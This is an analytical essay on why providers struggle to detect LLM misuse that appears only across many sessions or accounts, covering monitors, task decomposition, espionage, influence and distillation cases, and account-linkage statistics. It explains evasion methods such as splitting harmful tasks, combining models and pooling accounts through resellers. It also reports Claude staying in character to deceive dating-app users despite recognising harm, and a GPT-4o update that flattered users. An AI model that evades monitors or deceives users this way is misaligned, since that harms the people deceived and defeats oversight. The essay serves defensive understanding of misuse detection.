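# What is lost when no one can observe aggregate usage of a model

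## Who can see how a model is used

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code or commands for other software in response to a written request. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. A company that runs a model on its own or rented servers and answers these requests is an API provider. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

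People misuse both kinds of model for purposes such as fraud, extortion, espionage and breaking into computer systems. An observer can recognize some of this misuse from a single request, but some only by comparing many requests. Whether anyone can make that comparison depends more on how requests reach the model than on the model itself.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a programmer at a small company asks a model to check some code for security flaws. The programmer may be about to repair the code or to attack its owner, and could word the request the same way in either case.

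If the company uses the developer's own API, the text reaches servers that the developer controls. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, which can include prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers (programs that sort or score text). OpenAI also holds account details, billing records and usage statistics, so it can connect a text to a paying customer and count what passes through its API. Most of the monitoring is automatic. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy for its most capable models, no employee can read stored conversations by default, and a small set of approved reviewers can get access only through a process that records it, for example after an automated flag.

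A provider may also know its customer without knowing who is using the model, because the account may belong to a business whose own app has thousands of users. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts an incident in which a provider lacked information about its users. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide.

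The programmer's company might instead buy the same model through a cloud company, which rents out computing power and often resells other firms' models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS keeps the prompts and answers of Claude Fable 5 and its two successors for up to 30 days and may review them, and that Anthropic does not receive them. AWS also deals with the customer. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS emails the account's address when it suspects a violation, and may suspend access if the customer breaks the terms or fails to reply. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models on its Foundry service. OpenAI cannot see the prompts, while Microsoft looks for recurring signs of abuse, may pull a sample for review, and can slow or suspend an account.

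Who can see the text depends largely on contracts, which can change. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Text from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS, and today text from Fable 5 does too. Customers can also buy a separate product, "Claude Platform on AWS", for which Anthropic handles the stored text itself. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, tells its customers that Anthropic may run risk classifiers on what they send to Claude. Google Cloud can share logs of requests and responses for certain advanced models with some of the developers whose models it sells. So a developer may or may not see text sent through a cloud company. For a model like Fable 5, no single company holds all the text,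 since Anthropic stores the text from its own API and AWS stores the text from Bedrock.

AWS also stores different amounts of traffic for different models. It keeps all traffic to Fable 5, but for OpenAI's proprietary models it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. Most sessions that look harmless individually would never be flagged, so a search for them in the flagged traffic would find little.

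With an open-weight model, the programmer's company can use an inference host, a company that runs open-weight models for customers but usually did not develop them. The host must process the text to answer, but it need not keep it. Fireworks, one such host, has a *Zero Data Retention* policy under which prompts to open models and their answers exist only in temporary memory unless the customer opts in to logging. Fireworks does log metadata, such as the number of tokens (word fragments) in a request. A host can close a customer's account, but the customer can take the same weights to another host. The model's developer is not involved unless it also runs a hosting service.

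Who can observe a model's use can change over time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.AI, a Chinese developer, first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then widened access and opened an API, and finally published the full weights. Z.AI could observe the model's use while all of it ran through channels the company controlled, but once the weights were published, it could not observe the use of copies run by others.

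Finally, the company can download the weights and run the model on its own machine, so the request never leaves the building. Tse and colleagues write that after release, developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace an instance of misuse to its source. Z.AI co-wrote that framework and publishes open weights itself, which makes the concession somewhat more credible. The developer also cannot take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could do nothing comparable with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)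 likewise lists the inability to withdraw access and the inability to monitor use among five properties that distinguish downloadable models.

The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve, so a user may well run them on rented hardware instead of their own machine. The company renting out the hardware then at least has billing records.

| Arrangement | Who sees the text | Who knows the customer | Who sees total volume | Who can cut off access |
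|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer, mostly through automated systems | The developer, though often not the end user | The developer, for its own API | The developer |
| Same model through a cloud company | The cloud company; the developer under some contracts | The cloud company | The cloud company, for its own platform | The cloud company for one customer; the developer by withdrawing the model |
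| Open-weight model at an inference host | The host, at least while it processes the request | The host | Each host for its own service; no one across hosts | The host, for its own service only |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | The user | No one else | No one | No one |

### What an observer compares

A session is one conversation or agent run, with its own context. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions, such as running commands, instead of answering once. The programmer's request and the ten follow-up questions make up one session. An account is the identity under which a customer sends requests and pays for them. The programmer's company might have one account and two hundred sessions a week. Account linkage is evidence that one person or organisation controls several accounts, such as five supposedly unrelated accounts paying with the same card.

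An aggregate signal is evidence of misuse that appears only when someone compares many sessions or accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. The attack is hard to recognize from a single variation, which looks like an oddly worded question.

A single-session monitor is a classifier that judges each session without knowledge of any other. It might give the programmer's afternoon session a suspicion score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stateful monitor also uses evidence from earlier sessions, so the same 0.3 would count for more if four other accounts had probed the same code that week. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built and tested a stateful monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

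Such a monitor must find relevant earlier sessions even when their wording differs, which it can do by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. For example, "my parcel is late" and "where is my delivery?" have similar embeddings, while a question about income tax has a very different one. Brown and colleagues compare two embeddings by their dot product, multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher total indicates a closer match.

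The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that a monitor wrongly flags. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, a single-session monitor caught essentially all attacks that took place within one session at a false positive rate of 0.05. At that rate, a million harmless sessions produce 50,000 false alarms. If there were also 100 harmful sessions and the monitor caught every one, only about one flag in 500 would be correct. A monitor that is very good at recognising attacks can therefore still produce more flags than anyone could read through.

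### Stopping, discovering and measuring

A company that can observe how a model is used can stop a request, discover an operation, or measure how common a kind of misuse is. These require different amounts of observation, and a company may be able to do one but not the others.

Stopping a request means refusing it when it arrives or breaking off the answer. A single-session monitor with no memory is enough to do this when the harm is plain in the text. Anthropic offers some customers zero data retention, which means it does not store their prompts and answers, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* its real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic. Task decomposition is harder to stop, because the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere, so a monitor with no memory has little evidence to act on.

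When a model runs on the user's own machine, the developer depends on what it built into the weights to stop misuse. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model can easily switch it off. Refusals learned in training are only slightly harder to remove. A user can train the model further until it no longer refuses, and people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose.

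Discovering an operation means learning that a set of sessions belongs to one campaign, and if possible who is behind it and what they want. This can be valuable even days after the requests, since the provider can still close the accounts and warn the targets. It requires the provider to keep information across sessions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not sufficient, because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes much the same case, and mentions bad actors who coordinate across accounts. Neither company gives a figure for how much misuse takes this form, so their statements establish that it exists but give little indication of how common it is. The statements are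 more credible than most corporate statements about safety, however, because the position is a commercial disadvantage. Many of Anthropic's customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with stored conversations.

Measuring asks a statistical question: of all the use a model gets, what share is misuse of a given kind? A provider does not need to link any accounts to answer it for misuse that is visible within a session. It needs a representative sample of sessions, and it needs to know its monitor's error rates. Let *p* be the share of sampled sessions that the monitor flags, *f* its false positive rate, and *r* its recall, the share of harmful sessions it catches. If *m* is the true share of harmful sessions, then

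*p* = *r* *m* + *f* (1 − *m*), which gives *m* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose a monitor catches every harmful session, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and flags 5.1% of sessions overall. The estimated share of harmful sessions is then 0.001 / 0.95, or about one in a thousand. But if the false positive rate is really 5.1%, the estimate falls to zero. Rare misuse is therefore hard to measure even for a provider that sees everything on its platform. Misuse that shows only in aggregate is even harder to measure, because the provider has to discover the operations behind it before it can count them.

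For an open-weight model, even the total number of requests is unknown. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a website that distributes models, but one downloaded copy may sit unused while another answers a million requests. Without either the total or a representative sample, no one can calculate what share of requests are of a given kind.

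Of these three tasks, stopping an openly harmful request does not require a view across many users. Discovering a dispersed operation requires either that view or some other trace that ties the pieces together. Measurement depends more on broad coverage than on links between accounts. Where no one has a view across users, Tse and colleagues suggest three indirect sources: abuse seen on comparable proprietary APIs, technical monitoring of publicly hosted variants of a model, and warnings that companies share with one another. They grant that these sources do not close the gap, and claim only that the sources can reveal classes of misuse. Knowing that a class of misuse exists does not identify a particular operation or show how often the misuse occurs.

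## Misuse that no single conversation reveals

An operation can do harm even though none of its sessions contains anything harmful. A user can combine harmless parts into a harmful product (composition), repeat an acceptable act thousands of times (volume), or put ordinary answers to harmful use (context). Real operations often mix the three, but a provider needs different evidence to recognise each.

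### Composition

Suppose a harmful product has three components, each of which also has many legitimate uses. A user asks for each component in a separate session, then puts them together on their own computer, so no session contains the product. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), a paper on detecting this kind of misuse, points out that the agent starts afresh in each conversation, while the attacker can build on earlier ones.

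Suppose a provider has ten million customers, and in a given month one in a hundred asks for A, one in a hundred for B and one in a hundred for C. Asking for A puts a customer in a group of 100,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. If the three requests were unrelated, only about ten customers would make all of them by chance. The combination is therefore informative even though no single request is. In practice the group would be larger than ten, because people in some trades have honest reasons to need all three. And if a user sends each request from a different account, none of those accounts falls in the small group until the provider links them.

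This misuse is also hard to detect because only the user holds all the parts. Isak and Dressman contrast their problem with attacks in which someone introduces a flaw into a company's software through a series of innocent-looking changes. The company owns that software, so a reviewer can examine all the changes together. When a user collects A, B and C from a model, the provider has to reconstruct the set from whatever it has stored. The provider also cannot know in advance what to store, because A becomes incriminating only when B and C turn up.

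Researchers have studied task decomposition since at least 2023, when Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues described "Mosaic Prompts" in *LLM Censorship*. In this method, a user collects permissible answers in separate conversations and combines them into something the provider would have refused. Glukhov, Han and colleagues automated the idea in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), using one model to break a forbidden question into innocuous ones, put them to a larger model behind safety filters and combine the answers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt divided the work among different models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

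The 2024 work by Glukhov and colleagues also changed what counts as a failure. The usual test asks whether a model produced a forbidden output. They measured instead how far a whole set of answers moved the attacker towards the forbidden one. If the attacker gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of *p* beforehand and *q* afterwards, the leak is

*q* log(*q* / *p*).

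Someone guessing among four options gives each a probability of 0.25. If the answers to several innocuous questions raise one option's probability to 0.9, the leak is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15, although the model never gave a forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on this leakage must also make the model less useful, because honest users want the same information. A provider could refuse A, B and C to everyone, but that would mostly harm innocent users. Looking for the combination would do less harm, if the provider can do it.

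Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that an API provider sometimes cannot detect misuse even if it can observe all usage of its own model. In their set-up, the attacker gives the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong proprietary model and the easy but malicious part to a weaker open-weight model that does not refuse. In one test, the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Neither Claude 3 Opus nor Llama 2 70B succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time, the largest gain in the test. Another open-weight model, Mistral 7B, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. The models are long out of date, and the researchers relied on GPT-4 to grade the results, but the division of labour does not depend on those particular models. Even a provider that linked every account and kept every session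 would see only the harmless part, because the malicious step takes place on another model, whose use perhaps no one observes.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case of composition. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers had written software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The software also tracked progress and collected the results from many sessions, so the overall plan was kept outside the model.

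Someone reading one session would have seen a request to scan a system or check whether a login worked. The user claimed to be testing a client's defences for a cybersecurity firm. Real firms do this every day, and Anthropic writes that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Across sessions, the same operators were targeting many organisations at once. At the peak they sent thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace that Anthropic considers impossible for human hackers. Claude was also taking in far more data than it wrote out, which investigators took as a sign that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

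Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Anthropic does not say which measurement led to the detection, so other providers can learn little from the case about what to measure. Detection also came late, since the attackers' cover story worked long enough for them to launch their campaign. Afterwards Anthropic said it was prototyping early detection systems for such attacks and developing new techniques for investigating distributed operations, which suggests that its existing tools were not well suited to the job.

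The claim that every task looked legitimate is probably slightly overstated. The attackers had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value, which seems hard to reconcile with a defensive test. Some sessions may well have contained more evidence of misuse than the company's description implies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, allows a rough comparison between whole and divided requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran, but the safeguards were less consistent once the user split the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, so the size of the difference is unknown, though its direction agrees with Isak and Dressman's controlled tests. A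 group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons also spread its software work over many sessions, so that none revealed the full purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket and, when the test apparently failed, returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

### Volume

Rewriting a news article for a different audience is an ordinary request. In one case from the 2026 report, Anthropic traced a single account to a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The articles appeared on some 70 invented news sites under the names of nonexistent journalists, and more than 250 fake social media accounts promoted them. One rewritten article would have looked like slanted journalism at worst. Much of the evidence for a coordinated network was on the public web. The sites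 shared hosting and had once published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Most of the articles attracted little attention from real readers, so the harm was probably small relative to the amount of text.

High volume alone doesn't show misuse, because honest customers produce it too. A retailer may send thousands of near-identical requests for product descriptions. Anthropic describes a Kenyan user who had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, to pass for spontaneous comments by citizens, and who used the same template word for word to promote shops. A single session did contain some sign of misuse, because the user asked outright for posts that would look spontaneous. But counting requests would not distinguish the political posts from the marketing. A provider has to know what the user is repeating and who receives it. Volume also matters in illicit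 distillation, the covert collection of a model's answers to train another model, because one answer is of little use for training.

An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the service as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles that users saw were AI personas. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-15001, short for "Generative Threat Group", its label for those it catches misusing AI. The studio charged users to keep chatting and hired real people for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people.

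A single session looked like role-play or a companion app, both legitimate products. Its length was not unusual either. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, an average of fewer than a hundred per person. Anthropic writes that the deception and the money-making "were not visible from inside any exchange".

According to Anthropic's own account, individual conversations did contain some hints of the misuse. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. In a few of the exchanges that investigators sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway. Still, an app whose customers know they are talking to an AI might give similar instructions to keep a character believable. The decisive evidence was in the advertising, where the studio told customers that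 they were not talking to an AI.

The same script recurred across sessions, in thousands of personas and many throwaway accounts. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documentation described a component that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. Most of the accounts had ties to Chinese proxy networks, which supply resellers (services that sell access to other companies' models, often through a pool of accounts). Anthropic does not say what led it to the studio, but it says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts of this type, so the first lead may have had nothing to do with dating. Anthropic still saw only part of the operation, because models from other companies suggested replies for the hired workers and produced the profile pictures.

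### Context

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing to explain why a model often cannot recognise misuse. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model never sees it, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing phishing ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is much easier to identify afterwards, because an analyst can judge an account by hundreds of queries instead of one and may also know of an actual attack that used the model's output. Knowing of an attack matters more when the misuse depends on context, because one report from a victim can settle a case in which the analyst would learn very little from a hundred more ordinary emails.

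Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who had fraudulently obtained remote jobs at technology companies and were using Claude to do the work. About 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, and another 26% was other programming. Someone who read all of it would have seen a programmer at work. The harm came from who the operatives were and where their salaries went, since the jobs were meant to fund North Korea's weapons programmes. Anthropic discovered the accounts through public reporting and found more with intelligence from partners. Once it had this outside information, it could confirm the connection in its own logs.

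A procurement case from the 2026 report mixes ordinary requests with much more revealing ones. The user, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, sought goods with both civilian and military uses, including German-made magnetic field sensors, solar wafers for spacecraft and oxygen systems for aircrews. Anthropic judged that the customers were probably the Russian government and defence industry, but could not confirm this for some orders.

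Across sessions, one person used Claude to help buy unrelated specialist goods through intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, for delivery to Russia. The emails to suppliers obscured who would use the goods. In a typical session, Claude looked up suppliers, drafted a request for a quote or helped to write a tender document. Anthropic says that such requests "seem individually mundane", and that this makes procurement for weapons programmes particularly hard to identify.

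Most of the sessions showed no harm, but some did. The user also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director that openly described the arrangement as a way to evade European trade controls. A single-session monitor could in principle have flagged one of these briefings, so the case is weaker evidence for misuse visible only in aggregate than the word "mundane" suggests. Comparing sessions was still useful, because it connected the stated purpose to particular goods, suppliers and customers. Anthropic's only explanation of how it caught the user is that it detected violations of its usage policy and of its ban on use from unsupported regions. The user had hidden their location, and that may have been the first thing Anthropic noticed.

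### The cases that are missing

All of these accounts come from a company describing operations it caught. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the sources of its cases as detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available information. An operation that none of these sources picks up never becomes a case study, and no one knows how many such operations there are. Outsiders can check some of what Anthropic publishes, such as the fake news sites, but they cannot read the sessions, so they cannot verify the company's claim that a session looked harmless.

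The operations that Anthropic caught may also differ from those it missed. The espionage group worked at a speed no human could match, the procurement user stated the purpose in writing, and the dating-app studio relied on accounts that already looked irregular. An operation without such a giveaway is less likely to appear in a report, so the published cases probably make aggregate detection look easier than it is. There is also a bias in the other direction, because Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, which leaves out routine operations it caught quickly.

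## Linking accounts that belong to one operation

A user who spreads a task over several accounts stays hidden until the provider works out that one person controls them all. The provider rarely has direct proof. It usually has only the traces people leave when they open an account, pay for it and send requests, and it has to judge from these whether two accounts are more alike than two strangers' accounts would be.

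Linking accounts is usually easier than identifying who controls them. Forty accounts that share a payment card probably have one owner, but the provider may still not know whether that owner is a criminal gang or a university department.

### Signals of a common controller

Shared payment details are an obvious first check. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns of illicit distillation, and shared payment details helped connect accounts in the one the company attributes to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Honest businesses also pay for several teams with one card, so a match is better evidence of common funding than of misuse. The signal is weaker when each account has its own disposable card number.

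Matching network addresses need more careful interpretation. The security company Okta reports more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for an AI video service in one month, from only 251 addresses (Kirk, 2026, *Inside the underground market for AI access*). That is over 400 attempts per address, far too many for a household. But offices, universities and mobile networks also put many people behind one address, so two accounts sharing an address is weak evidence that they belong to one operation. Operators can also hide their own addresses by sending traffic through a proxy, which passes requests on under a different address.

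Request metadata is information that accompanies a request's text, such as the time it was sent or the software that sent it. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata from another campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Such a match can identify who controls the accounts as well as link them. Anthropic does not say which details matched. Publishing those details would help operators remove them, but outsiders cannot judge how good the match was without them. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, says some intermediaries already disguise users' metadata automatically.

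Timing can also connect accounts. Suppose five accounts each send 80 requests an hour, and whenever one stops, the other four rise to 100. Unrelated users would have no reason to keep the total constant, but a program that divides one queue of work among five accounts would do it automatically. Anthropic saw synchronised traffic across the DeepSeek accounts and interpreted it as this kind of load balancing. Being active at the same time of day is much weaker evidence, since most people in a time zone work similar hours.

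Accounts in one operation may also send similar prompts. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Any customer might write that, but Anthropic describes variations arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. A provider can find such variations by comparing embeddings. It then has to rule out shared software, because every copy of a popular app may send the same hidden instructions with its user's question.

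When a provider bans a group of accounts, the same work may reappear on others. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, and that the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Such a move is unusually good evidence that one operation runs both pools, because the provider chose when to impose the ban. Unrelated customers are unlikely to take over a banned group's work just after it loses access, though they might start similar projects in the same week. A move to a newly released model is weaker evidence. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a Claude release, but many honest customers also want to try a new model immediately.

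The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price. A provider can use these signs to decide which accounts to examine, but they do not link one account to another.

### How weak signals add up

Several matches that prove little individually can be convincing together. Likelihood ratios are one way to combine them. A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of pairs of accounts with the same controller that show it, divided by the share of unrelated pairs that show it.

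Suppose one operator runs 1% of a provider's accounts, and everyone else has a single account. If an analyst picks two accounts at random, the chance that both belong to the operator is about 1 in 10,000. The analyst then finds that the two accounts match in four ways. The percentages here are made up for illustration.

| Signal | Share of same-controller pairs | Share of unrelated pairs | Likelihood ratio |
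|---|---|---|---|
| Same block of network addresses | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Same card issuer | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Opened within the same hour | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| Near-identical first prompts | 60% | 1% | 60 |

Even the strongest signal, the matching prompts, would raise the probability of a common controller only to about 0.6%. With all four, the analyst multiplies the starting odds by every ratio:

(1 / 10,000) × 20 × 10 × 30 × 60 = 36.

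Odds of 36 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 97%.

The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent both among unrelated pairs of accounts and among pairs with one controller. In unrelated pairs, for example, two accounts that share a network must be no more likely than other pairs to have opened in the same hour.

This assumption fails for a university class in which the teacher asks everyone to open an account at the start of the lesson and paste in the same exercise. The students' accounts then match on three of the four signals: network, opening hour and prompts. Suppose that, because of such classes, 10% of the unrelated pairs that share a network also opened in the same hour, and half of those used near-identical prompts. The three matches then occur together in 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.1%, of unrelated pairs, compared with 0.0002% under independence. If nothing else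 changes, the combined likelihood ratio falls from 360,000 to 720. The probability of a common controller falls from 97% to about 7%, so an analyst who relied on the first calculation would wrongly link about 14 of every 15 such pairs.

The number of comparisons makes this worse. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If the signals were independent, about 50,000 unrelated pairs would match in all four ways by chance, but including the classes raises that to about 25 million. The analyst could count the three related matches as one piece of evidence and look for something a lesson could not produce, such as work that moves from one account to the other after a ban.

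Errors in linking two accounts can also affect larger groups. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares an address with a third, a provider may put all three in one group. One wrong link can therefore put a whole class of students in the same group as a criminal operation.

### The distillation campaigns

Illicit distillation is the best-documented case of account linkage. Developers routinely distill their own models by training small ones on the answers of larger ones. But Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer that wants millions of Claude's answers has to use accounts that hide its identity. Collecting answers on this scale leaves many traces to compare across accounts.

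In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax using metadata and infrastructure, then checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which Anthropic says made them harder to recognise as one operation.

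The September report also described much larger campaigns. Anthropic says Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then used the results to train Qwen models.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts that Anthropic mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
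| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Two main pools, one of nearly 5,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
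| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

The totals cover different lengths of time, which exaggerates some of the differences. Alibaba's total is more than 12 times DeepSeek's July figure, but its daily average of about 1.6 million exchanges is only about twice DeepSeek's.

Anthropic had already given a lower figure for Alibaba. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had told US senators in a letter of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. The letter was dated June 10 and covered April 22 to June 5, according to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place in the remaining eight weeks, an average of about 2.2 million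 a day. That is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million, but it would mean that the campaign more than tripled its daily rate after Anthropic had discovered it. Otherwise, Anthropic's first count missed a large part of the traffic.

The number of requests per account also varied widely between these campaigns. On Alibaba's busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests, or roughly 850 each. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, although the accounts may have carried other traffic. A strict limit on each account's use would have hampered Alibaba but probably not affected Moonshot.

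### Resellers

Chinese developers mostly reached Claude through resellers, some of which people in the trade call "transfer stations". According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, a House Foreign Affairs Committee report found that after American developers tightened their controls, Chinese users and firms kept using US models through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries.

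Resellers also have ordinary customers, who want a cheaper service or access from a country where the developer doesn't offer it. Kirk found discounts of 70% to 90% on standard subscription prices. One reseller pooled $100 promotional credits from AWS and had nearly 900 active users, a number the operators exposed by misconfiguring their service. Others steal access from legitimate customers and resell it. Okta has an interest in the subject because it sells protection against account theft, but the exposed user count is unusually direct evidence that this market exists.

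A reseller has commercial reasons to serve all its customers through one shared pool of accounts. It can move a customer to another account when one reaches its limit, and no single ban interrupts the service. Mixing customers' requests also helps hide a distillation operation. Suppose a reseller spreads 100,000 distillation requests over 20,000 accounts, each of which also carries 95 requests from other people. Only 5 of the 100 requests on each account belong to the operation, so a reviewer who opened one account would mostly see programming questions and homework. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed in unrelated requests to make detection harder.

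Linking accounts can reveal a reseller without revealing its customers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to divide the traffic request by request to attribute it correctly. Anthropic does not explain how it did this, but it may have used the fixed instruction that Alibaba added. Because the totals for each company depend on this division, they are less certain than the finding that the accounts belonged to one network.

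A customer may be passing on prompts written by other people. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own users' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Those users did not know Claude was involved. Anthropic also found a reseller relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, including a researcher writing a grant application on pox viruses.

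Some developers obtained conversations with Claude without sending the prompts themselves. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations from data vendors, who had obtained them through intermediaries. MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. Because people wrote these prompts for their own purposes, the prompts may not have the repetitive structure that exposed other campaigns. A provider could still discover the reseller, but would have trouble showing that anyone was collecting the answers for training.

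### What the accused companies and others have said

Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek did not answer a query Bloomberg sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the companies named in the US agencies' advisory responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and China's commerce ministry said the accusations were groundless.

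Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes an expert, Tian Feng, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back competitors. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months after the article appeared. Distillation is common, as Anthropic concedes, but that does not address the fake accounts.

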